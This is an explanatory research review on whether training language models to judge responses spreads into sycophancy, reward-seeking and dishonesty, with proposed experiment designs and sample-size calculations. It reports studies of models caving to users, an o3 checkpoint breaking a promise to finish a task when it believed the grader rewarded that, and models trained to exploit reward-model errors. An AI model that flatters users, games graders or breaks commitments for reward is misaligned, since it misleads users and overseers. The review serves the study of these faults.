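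Sharma and colleagues found a bias toward sycophancy in the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When a user stated a misconception, the preference model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher if it came with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic response higher 45% of the time. Training Claude 2 with this preference model increased some kinds of sycophancy, but using it to pick the best of several responses from another model reduced two kinds. The preference model was separate from the model it was used to train, so these results concern how an evaluator's rewards affect another model, not how learning to evaluate changes a model's own responses.

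*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reports that training a model towards high scores risks making it more sycophantic when sycophantic responses are overrepresented among its high-scoring ones. For example, if 20% of a model's responses are sycophantic but 30% of its top-scoring responses are, this training will increase sycophancy. A judge can therefore sometimes reward agreement without making the model more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that GRPO can also make a model more sycophantic when a judge's written rubric treats validation or deference as a sign of supportiveness.

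### How much preference data is to blame

Two recent studies tested open models after successive stages of training to find out where sycophancy begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have three to eight billion parameters. It measured how often each model abandoned a right answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinion, and protected a user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows scores averaged over the three models, in percent; higher scores mean more sycophancy.

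| Test | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning right answers | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with opinions | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protecting self-image | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's final stage of RLVR produced a larger increase of 11.7 points on the opinion test.

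Preference data may still contribute more to sycophancy than these figures suggest. Much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had already had preference training, so the open models could have picked up its effects by imitation. Yang and colleagues also found that the preferred responses in all three models' preference data scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

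Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy begin at different stages of training. Base models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Caving to such objections appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this caving in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

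Base models gave in most often in the first study and rarely in the second, but the tests were quite different. Yang and colleagues' simulated users added arguments and citations, and another model graded the free-form replies, whereas Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and multiple-choice answers.

Yao and colleagues show that a model can change fewer answers in response to suggestions even when the suggestions influence it no less. They measured how far the log-probability of the model's own answer exceeded that of the suggested answer, and how much the suggestion reduced this lead. A suggestion that removes 2 units can overturn an answer with a lead of 1 but not one with a lead of 4. Post-training made the typical lead over the runner-up two to twenty times as large. Training a model to evaluate responses might similarly reduce caving just by making the model more confident, which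 would also make it less likely to correct its wrong answers.

In conversation, the trained models' confidence in an answer often did little to stop them from giving in to the user. When the user suggested a wrong alternative after the models had answered, they adopted it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had originally got right. When the same suggestion appeared before the question, they adopted it on 12% to 52%.

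Preference training therefore seems to be a small and inconsistent cause of sycophancy in these models. But this training taught the models to write the preferred responses, not to judge which response people would prefer, so neither study shows how learning to predict people's preferences would change a model's own answers.

### The missing before-and-after test

No published study appears to have measured how often a model gives in to users before and after it is trained to judge responses. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) comes closest. The researchers added an *observer* role to Qwen3.6-27B, in which the model answers questions about its own behaviour as an assistant. They trained the observer with SFT, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions of the assistant's behaviour. The two roles shared weights.

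Observer training made the assistant's misbehaviour easier to detect. One test checked whether the assistant had shifted its judgment towards the user's view in 1,500 responses to moral dilemmas. Other tests covered lying, cheating on programming tasks and similar faults. Each detection method's score was the chance that it would rate a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one, so guessing scores 0.5. Asking the assistant directly about its behaviour scored 0.776 on average before observer training and 0.892 afterwards, and the gains were especially large on sycophancy.

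Sycophancy can become easier to detect without becoming less common. The assistant may have become better at reporting it, or its sycophancy may have become more obvious. A separate model that read only the transcripts improved only slightly at detecting it, from 0.828 to 0.848, which suggests that more obvious sycophancy was not the main cause. The experiment is also a poor test of spillover, because the researchers trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before.

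### Correcting mistakes without caving

A related experiment shows that a model can learn to correct more mistakes while caving to users less, at least when the reward treats the two separately. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models to answer a science question, read a user's comment on the answer, and answer again. The paper calls the second answer the "critic" stage, but this is not evaluator training because the model gives a new answer rather than a verdict.

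The comments challenged the answer, asked the model to check it or supported it, but never revealed the solution, so the model could not simply learn to change its answer after every comment. The reward was 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for abandoning a right answer.

The table shows results, as percentages, for the nine-billion-parameter model, averaged over tests of chemistry, biology and earth science. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that became right, and the cave rate is the share of right answers that became wrong, both calculated from Xu and colleagues' averages.

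| Training | First answers right | Correction rate | Cave rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 44.9 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Separate rewards for correcting and holding firm | 46.6 | 15.2 | 3.6 |
| Separate rewards, plus a second model to settle the answer | 46.6 | 25.4 | 9.8 |

Rewarding only the final answer led the model to make corrections more often, and also to give in more often. Separate rewards tripled the correction rate and made the model give in less often. The reduction in giving in is less certain, because it amounts to about six answers across three tests that seem to have had only about 620 questions in total.

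The complete system, which added a second model to read the candidate answers and choose a final one, raised accuracy after the comment from 45.4% before training to 55.6%, because the extra corrections outnumbered the extra mistakes. But it also caved more often than the untrained model. With four billion parameters, its cave rate rose from about 4% before training to about 15%. Xu and colleagues emphasize the gain in accuracy, but a user who starts with a right answer is worse off with this system.

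Their other tests support the worry that a model under pressure to find mistakes will also change good answers. When they raised the penalty for staying wrong from 0.1 to 0.4, the model corrected fewer answers and caved more. Stronger SFT tended to increase both correcting and caving. Most rewards for verdicts penalize a judge for rejecting a correct solution, which might teach some restraint, but nobody has tested whether that restraint carries over to conversations with users.

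### Judging a user's sums

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge answers, using rewards that favoured agreement. Each example contained a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, which the model had to classify as correct or incorrect. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and 0 for rejecting a right one. For approving a wrong answer it was s, a number between 0.5 and 1.5 that varied across examples, and for approving a right answer it was the larger of 1 and s.

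Let p be the probability that the user is right. If s is at least 1, approving always earns s, while rejecting earns 1 − p on average, so rejecting never earns more. If s is 0.5, approving earns 0.5 + 0.5p on average, so rejecting earns more only when p is below one third.

In the main condition, a label in the prompt indicated the size of s by describing how easily the evaluator would accept a wrong answer. One control had no label, and another had labels in random order. At test time, the label described a strict evaluator, a setting the model had not seen in training. Harris and colleagues repeated each condition nine times.

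| Training | False agreement (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No labels | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Random labels | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct labels | 21.6 | 73.8 |

With correct labels, false agreement fell by more than half on average, but three of the nine runs failed to learn the distinction. Without useful labels, rewarding agreement barely changed false agreement. If s was spread evenly over its range, approving a wrong answer earned an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so these copies had no incentive to become more honest.

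Harris and colleagues measured agreement only in the judging task, so they did not test whether the model also became less likely to accept a user's mistake in ordinary conversation. False agreement rose again when the label described a more lenient evaluator. The model had learned to adjust its verdicts to the evaluator's standards, which could itself become a kind of sycophancy.

### Reward-seeking

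A model that grades itself can raise its reward by inflating its grades, but a model with a separate grader has to work out what that grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, because a model that follows the grader then behaves the same way as one that follows the developer.

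To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy reads that the grader rewards a behaviour f and the developer prefers the opposite. The second copy reads the reverse. If R is how often a copy shows behaviour f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, developer prefers the opposite) − R(developer prefers f, grader prefers the opposite).

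A positive gap means that the model favours the grader's preference over the developer's. Both preferences have to be described, because a model given only the grader's might assume that the developer wanted the same thing. The researchers also avoid stating these preferences in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise the test and change its behaviour.

One study tested how beliefs about the grader and OpenAI's leadership affected checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one programming task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool but could not finish without it. When a late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With those beliefs reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The beliefs had less effect on an earlier checkpoint, which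 broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. On 14 programming tests, the tendency to side with the grader on coding style also grew during training, though the amount varied by test. These results come from unfinished checkpoints, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and fine-tuning on invented documents could have changed more than the intended beliefs.

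The method gave sensible results on models with known habits. The researchers trained copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and the method identified the right target for each copy on short programming tasks. In another copy, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the gap in favour of the grader averaged 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A similarly trained Kimi K2.5 changed much less, according to the researchers' shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026).

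The o3 results come from training on tasks rather than on grading, so a model can become more reward-seeking without evaluator training. Evaluator training could still add to the problem by teaching the model more about what graders reward.

### From knowing a grader's mistakes to exploiting them

An experiment at Anthropic shows how a model might use such knowledge. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors of reward models. One such error was giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even where it does not belong. The researchers then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of these errors, holding out the other five.

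Reading the documents barely changed how often the model exploited the errors. After the second stage, it exploited them more often, including the five held-out errors that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. It also began to exploit new errors described in a news article in the prompt. Copies that skipped the documents did this much less, so the model seems to have combined its knowledge of graders with a learned habit of pleasing them.

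In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in Llama 3.3 70B. They replaced reinforcement learning with DPO on pairs of responses that exploited the errors to different degrees. The resulting model exploited held-out errors more often, but a copy trained with SFT only on high-reward responses did not.

Practice as a grader could give a model the same kind of knowledge as the documents do. A model that learns to predict preference labels also learns the labellers' mistakes, such as preferring answers that are long or agree with them. If later training rewards its answers for exploiting some of those mistakes, it might start to exploit the others. CompassJudger-2 had practised using Arena-Hard's grading criteria, and its higher score on that benchmark could be a mild example.

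There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over fully. Marks and colleagues described the errors in plain words, but a judge would have to infer them from thousands of labels. The judge might then apply what it learned only to its verdicts, since a model's judging and answering can change separately. The Anthropic model also had to be trained directly to exploit the errors before it used what it had read.

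A modified version of the experiment could settle the question. One copy of a model would be trained to predict the verdicts of a grader with the 52 errors, and a control copy would get the same amount of training on ordinary answers. Both would then be rewarded for exploiting 47 of the errors. If the first copy exploited the remaining five more often than the control did, practice as a grader would have made it better at pleasing graders.

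## Measuring the change

No published experiment appears to have measured accuracy, style, honesty and sycophancy in the same model with and without evaluator training. Most of the methods needed already exist, and the main difficulty is choosing what to compare the trained model with.

### The copies to compare

The experimenter starts with one model that already answers ordinary requests and trains several copies of it, called *arms*. Every trained arm gets the same amount of computation. Matching the number of training steps would not ensure this, because a judging prompt contains a whole response and can make a step take much more computation.

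| Arm | Training | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | None | The total change in each other arm |
| Generation-only control | Answering alone | The effect of further training |
| Verdict-only | Judging, with no teacher's text and no verdicts used as rewards for answers | Practice at judging |
| Mixed | Half judging, half answering | Whether the effect lasts when the model also practises answering |
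| Shuffled labels | The verdict-only examples, with the labels in random order | The format of judging |
| Teacher's answers | A teacher's solutions to the questions it critiqued | Teacher content |
| Frozen judge | Answering, with rewards from a separate, fixed judge | The reward route |

Let m be any measure of a model's answers to ordinary prompts, such as their average length. The measured spillover is

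S = m(judge-trained arm) − m(generation-only control).

The untouched model is still needed, because S can be negative when judging practice shortens answers or when answering practice lengthens them.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives a good reason to include a trained control. Kaplan studied how training on harmful medical advice changes a model's conduct. Training on *correct* medical advice, the control, lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 points. It lowered the rate for Qwen3.5-9B by 31 points when that model answered without reasoning. If Kaplan had compared the harmful-advice models only with the original ones, a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning would have been attributed to the harmful content.

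The model in the shuffled-label arm reads the same solutions and writes verdicts in the same format as the model in the verdict-only arm, but it cannot learn which solutions are right. Any difference between the two should therefore come from learning to judge correctly. Both arms have the same share of "incorrect" labels, so this comparison would miss a general suspicion learned from reading many faulty solutions. The experimenter could test for this by varying the share of faulty solutions.

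The arm trained on the teacher's answers is useful only if a stronger model wrote the critiques. A stricter control would train a model to correct flawed responses without evaluating them.

Researchers can isolate the reward route by training two copies of the model with rewards from the same frozen judge, while also training one of them to judge. Because both copies are rewarded by the same judge, a difference between their responses would suggest direct spillover. A difference between the copy not trained to judge and the generation-only control would suggest an effect of the reward route. A third copy, trained to judge and rewarded according to its own current verdicts, would show what a changing judge adds.

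### Choosing and checking the prompts

The test prompts should look like ordinary requests for facts, advice, essays or code. They should not contain a candidate response, a rubric or a request for a score, since any of these could lead the model to act as a judge. The experimenter should separately report conversations in which the user asks "Are you sure?", because that question invites the model to re-examine its answer.

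Some prompts should come from the fields in the training data and others from elsewhere. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) removes every test item from the training field to test for wider changes in behavior. For example, a model trained to judge programs would be asked about medicine or etiquette.

Before trusting a difference between arms, the experimenter should check that the test finds no difference where none exists. Kaplan had every arm answer each question twice and compared the two sets of answers. For the questions about whether a model seeks more power or resources than it needs, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 arms, the number expected by chance.

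Experimenters can also check the test by creating a change of known size. Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that was harmful, to find out how large that share had to be for the test to detect a change. For evaluator training, an experimenter could train extra copies of the model on answers of which 5%, 10% or 25% are sycophantic. If the test misses the change in the 10% copy, it would probably also miss an equally small effect of evaluator training.

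Models that can reason before answering need testing with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the Qwen3.5-9B copy trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful gave the aligned answer to the questions about power and resources only 1.2 points less often than the copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the gap was 30.4 points. One of Kaplan's explanations is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reinforcement learning on verdicts trains the model to reason at length, so its side effects might appear mostly with reasoning on.

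### Style

Length is the simplest measure of style. The experimenter should record it separately for each kind of prompt, and count the model's reasoning apart from its final answer. The report should give the median as well as the mean, because a few very long responses can greatly raise the mean. It should also state how many answers hit the length limit, since their true length is unknown.

Many other measures of style actually measure length. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained models to reason in Greek and tried to measure how often the reasoning went in circles. Every measure of repetition they tried tracked length. The experimenter should therefore count backtracking words per thousand tokens, and also count actual returns to earlier steps in a sample of answers.

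The experimenter should count hedges such as "probably" and "I think" separately for right and wrong answers. An increase mainly in the wrong answers is an improvement, but an increase across all answers may only mean that the model has become more cautious. Formatting is easier to count. Besides headings and lists, the experimenter should look for leftovers from the evaluation training, such as a score or the word "correct" at the end of an ordinary answer.

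Perplexity under the starting model can reveal a change that none of these counts was designed to find. The samples must be ordinary answers, not judgments. The opening of an answer is often harder to predict than the rest, so a shorter answer can have a higher perplexity just because it is short. Comparing only the first 200 tokens of each answer would reduce this problem. If the judge-trained model's answers still have a higher perplexity than the control's, its style has moved further from the original, but someone has to read the answers to find out how.

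### Quality

A judge from outside the experiment should compare open-ended answers from the different arms. The trained model must not be the judge, because training may have changed its standards along with its answers. For example, if it has learned to prefer brief responses as a judge and its own answers have become briefer, it will rate them more favorably for that reason.

Models may also favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test on medical questions in which every judge ranked its own answer between 0.32 and 2.94 places higher than the rest of the panel did. How much of this pattern is bias remains disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard, and recommends checking how often the judge would choose a wrong answer from an equally capable model. *Self- and Other-Labels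 Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that apparent self-preference disappeared under such controls. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour other models from their own family, so judges from unrelated families are the safest choice.

An outside judge has biases too. Kaplan argues that these largely cancel when the same judge rates a model before and after training. That is true of a fixed bias, such as general generosity, but a preference about length doesn't cancel if training has changed the length of the answers. Length preferences also differ between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured how judges responded to padding in an answer. Three models favoured the longer version, a Claude model slightly favoured the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

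A length-controlled win rate corrects for this. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, the calculation fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices and then sets the difference in length to zero. In simplified form,

P(win) = σ(a + bL),

where L is how much longer the arm's answer is, b is the judge's taste for length, and a is everything else. The controlled win rate is σ(a). Suppose a is 0.1, b is 0.4 and the arm's answers are always one unit longer. The arm wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of the comparisons, but its controlled rate is σ(0.1), or 52%.

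Correcting for style can reverse a ranking. In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a model trained on the preferences of the reward model Skywork had the highest win rate on Arena-Hard before this correction, at 55.1%. The correction lowered its win rate by 4.8 points and raised that of a model trained with written rubrics by 2.8 points, to 57.0%. But it can also remove a real gain if the longer answers contain useful detail, so both rates belong in the results.

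### Honesty

To measure calibration, the experimenter asks every arm the same questions, all with known answers, and requests confidence in the same way each time. The experimenter can then compare the arms' Brier scores and calibration errors. The wording of the answers needs a separate check, in which an outside judge estimates how sure each answer sounds without seeing the model's stated confidence. The experimenter can compare these estimates with how often answers that sound equally sure are right.

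A false statement is only dishonest if the model has reason to know better, so the experimenter needs evidence of what the model otherwise believes. Suppose a model playing a shop assistant tells a customer that a twice-discounted coat costs £35, when the correct price is £36. The experimenter then asks for the price in several neutral ways in fresh conversations. If the model keeps answering £36, the £35 contradicts what it can work out for itself, but if it keeps answering £35, it has made a mistake.

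The experimenter has to repeat these neutral questions in every arm, because evaluator training may change what a model knows. Letting the model answer in its own words is best, because picking the true statement from a list is close to judging, and a judge-trained model might do better at that without knowing more. The final measure is the share of false statements among cases where the model answered correctly under neutral questioning.

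### Sycophancy

A test of caving under pushback has to report two rates together. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, k the cave rate and c the correction rate. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, writes the change in accuracy as

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

Pushback therefore helps when a is below c/(c + k).

A single rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish caving from correcting. Suppose two models each get 90% of questions right at first and change 9.5% of their answers under pushback. The first abandons 5% of its right answers (its cave rate) and fixes 50% of its wrong ones (its correction rate), so its accuracy rises by half a percentage point. The second has a cave rate of 10% and a correction rate of 5%, so its accuracy falls by 8.5 percentage points.

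The length limit on the model's reply must also be high enough for it to finish. Lee asked Qwen3-4B multiple-choice questions, objected to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let the model write a reply before giving its final choice. The table shows how this limit changed the results for three models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Figures are percentages, except in the last column, which is in points.

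| Model | Limit (tokens) | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 256 | 16.9 | 27.3 | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1,024 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |

With the short limit, pushback seemed only to hurt the Qwen models, but with the long one they corrected about 43% of their mistakes. Evaluator training may change the length of a model's replies. If it does, a tight limit would cut off more replies from the wordier arm before they reached a conclusion, and a difference in length would look like a difference in sycophancy.

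Lee's results for OLMo-2-7B show why the final answer and the tone need separate measures. When Lee made the model choose again after a user's objection, without writing a reply first, it never changed its answer. When it wrote a full reply first, it abandoned about a fifth of its right answers. It also opened 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, often before giving the same answer again. Lee tested only one wording of the objection and models of at most eight billion parameters.

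Two further adjustments make the arms easier to compare. If evaluator training helps a model solve harder problems, its right answers will include more that it gives with low confidence, and that alone could raise its cave rate. The experimenter should therefore also compare the arms on questions that both got right. Yao and colleagues go further and sort questions into five groups by how far the right answer leads the suggested one, then compare models at the same lead. Even in the group with the largest leads, their fully trained models dropped between 6% and 52% of right answers after a bare objection.

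The test should also include users who are right, users who give reasons, and users who state an opinion before asking. For sycophancy towards graders, the paired-document measure of reward-seeking would show whether judge training makes a model's beliefs about a grader affect its responses more.

### Capability loss or changed conduct

A model that has become less capable can look as if its values have changed. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misalignment and measured eight kinds of misconduct. Some tests, including those of sycophancy and deception, compared the response with a reference answer, so a model that had forgotten a fact could score worse on them without becoming less honest.

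To catch this, they also measured capability with three tests that need no judge, on science, mathematics and following instructions. They flagged a result as doubtful if misconduct rose and average capability fell by more than five points. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest rise in misconduct, but its capability also fell by 6.7 points, so some of the apparent misalignment may be lost ability. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability, 5.9 points, with a much smaller rise in misconduct, so lost ability does not always produce a high misconduct score.

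A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model agrees with 80% of a user's false claims when it doesn't know the truth and 10% when it does. If it lacks the knowledge to judge 10% of the claims, it agrees with 17% overall (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10%). If training doubles that share to 20%, overall agreement rises by seven points to 24%, even though the model treats claims it knows to be false the same way as before.

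The opposite mistake seems more likely with evaluator training, which has often improved accuracy. If the share of unfamiliar claims fell from 20% to 10%, the same model would appear to have become more honest. In both cases, the experimenter can avoid the mistake by first asking each question neutrally, then measuring conduct on the questions that both arms can answer.

A change in answer format can also look like a loss of ability. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that all 12 of their fine-tuned models scored lower on common-sense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Similarly, a judge-trained model could score lower on mathematics because it ends its solutions with a verdict instead of an answer, even if it can still solve the problems.

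The size of a change also depends on how the experimenter expresses it. Domingues and colleagues divide each rise in misconduct by the room left for it to rise:

(r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before).

This measure divides the rise in a rate by the largest rise possible, so a rise from 70% to 85% counts as 0.5, while a rise from 10% to 25% counts as only 0.17. The models' starting rates of deception were between 46% and 70%, so the plain difference in percentage points is easier to interpret.

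Experimenters should report results for each behaviour separately. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on a popular eight-question test of misalignment, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. But with many measures, a few will show a difference by chance, so experimenters should name the main measure before training begins and apply a stricter significance threshold to the others.

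### How many prompts

Suppose the generation-only control caves on 20.0% of 1,000 prompts and the judge-trained arm caves on 23.5% of another 1,000. In every case, the model's first answer was right. The spillover is 3.5 points, with a standard error of

√( 0.200 × 0.800 / 1,000 + 0.235 × 0.765 / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0184.

The 95% interval is 3.5 ± 1.96 × 1.84 points, or about −0.1 to 7.1, so the result is compatible with no effect and with an effect twice as large as the estimate.

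To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.5 points at the usual 5% level, each arm needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.200 × 0.800 + 0.235 × 0.765) / 0.035² ≈ 2,200

prompts. With 1,000, the smallest difference the test would detect that reliably is 2.8 standard errors, or about 5.2 points.

Giving both arms the same prompts makes the test more precise. Suppose both arms cave on 12.0% of the 1,000 prompts, only the control caves on a further 8.0%, and only the judge-trained arm caves on a further 11.5%. The totals are the same as before, but the standard error falls to

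√( [0.115 + 0.080 − 0.035²] / 1,000 ) ≈ 0.0139,

and the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 6.2 points. The saving depends on how often the two arms cave on the same prompts.

New questions add more information than reworded versions of the same ones. Kaplan tested six versions of each question and found that the similarity among the answers increased the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three. With a threefold increase, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 333 independent ones. Better scoring would not have helped much either, because the scoring model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability.

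If the interval includes zero, the experimenter should say how large an effect could remain. Kaplan uses a 90% interval for this and reports the smallest range around zero that contains the whole interval. For the first invented result, the 90% interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.5 points, so the experiment could rule out only effects larger than 6.5 points in either direction. It did not show that judging had no effect on caving.

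### Why more prompts are not enough

These calculations treat each arm as one fixed model. They show how precisely the experiment measured those two models, but the question is what evaluator training usually does. If the experimenter repeated the training with another random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, both models would be somewhat different.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the seed, and got average accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they were trying to explain. The length of the model's reasoning was steadier, at 132, 148 and 152 words, so the number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the measure.

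Let τ be the standard deviation between runs of the same training. Even with unlimited prompts, the standard error of a comparison with s seeds per arm is

τ √(2/s).

If τ is 4 points for the cave rate, one seed per arm gives a standard error of 5.7 points, which is larger than a spillover of 3.5 points. Detecting that spillover with 80% power would take about 2 × (2.8 × 4 / 3.5)², or 21, seeds per arm. If τ is only 1 point, the same formula gives fewer than two, but two runs are too few to estimate τ.

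Existing experiments do not settle which case is more typical. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports fairly stable results from reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 0.7 to 1 point for models with seven billion parameters and about half a point or less for models with 32 billion. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, the results of reinforcement learning varied more between seeds than between the two rewards it compared, and with one reward the sign of the effect depended on the seed. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports that at one DPO setting, the variance across five seeds on tests of logic, format and sycophancy was at least 27 times as large for Mistral-7B as for Llama-2-7B.

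A model's behaviour may vary more between training runs than its accuracy does. In Feng, Goodman and colleagues' puzzle experiment, repeated runs of the same training differed widely in how often the model admitted failure. A sensible first step is therefore to train the generation-only control with several seeds and measure how much each behaviour varies. If computation is limited, most of the remaining seeds should go to the verdict-only arm and its control, because the main result depends on them.

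### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for changes in a model's internal activity. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are directions in that activity associated with traits such as sycophancy. To find one, a researcher averages the model's activity over sycophantic responses and subtracts the average over honest ones. If v is the resulting vector and h is the average activity during a new response, the reading is

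h · v / ‖v‖.

A higher reading means that the activity lies further in the sycophantic direction.

Readings of this kind can detect changes that don't show in a model's answers. In Kaplan's experiment, the reading for power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, though the model's answers with reasoning on stayed almost the same. But training on correct advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as adding the harmful advice then did. A higher reading therefore shows that a model has changed, but researchers need a matched control to tell whether the change is harmful. On some traits, two runs with different seeds differed by about 20% of the full effect, while changing the test prompts altered the readings by only 1% to 3%.

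Persona vectors may not track sycophancy under reinforcement learning. In a small experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reward penalized responses that a judge found deferential to the user. The judge's deference score fell by 4 and 7 points out of 100 in two runs, but the reading on the sycophancy vector rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. When the reward also penalized the reading, the reading fell sharply but the judge's score barely moved. Experimenters who use a persona vector as a measure should therefore keep it out of the reward.

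Running the trained model's answers through the untouched model helps to show where a change in a reading comes from. If the untouched model gives the same reading for those answers, the change comes from the wording of the answers. If only the trained model gives a different reading, its internal processing has changed as well. In the small experiment, the rise came almost entirely from the wording.

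Internal activity might also help predict side effects before training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of four base models, each on one of 49 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They measured how each copy's support for 66 values changed, then tested whether similarities between the values could have predicted these changes. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted them, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on internal activity, recorded while the model read responses for and against each value, reached 0.45.

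The highest possible score for any such method was about 0.89. Training on candour might reduce kindness more than training on kindness reduces candour, for example, but the similarity between the two values is the same in both directions.

One of the methods estimates the direction in which training examples would push the model's activity. An experimenter could apply it to judging examples and compare the resulting direction with the vectors for sycophancy, honesty and other traits. Liu and colleagues did not test judging data, and a correlation of 0.45 is too weak to replace measurements of the trained model. But the comparison could help decide which behaviours to test with the most prompts.
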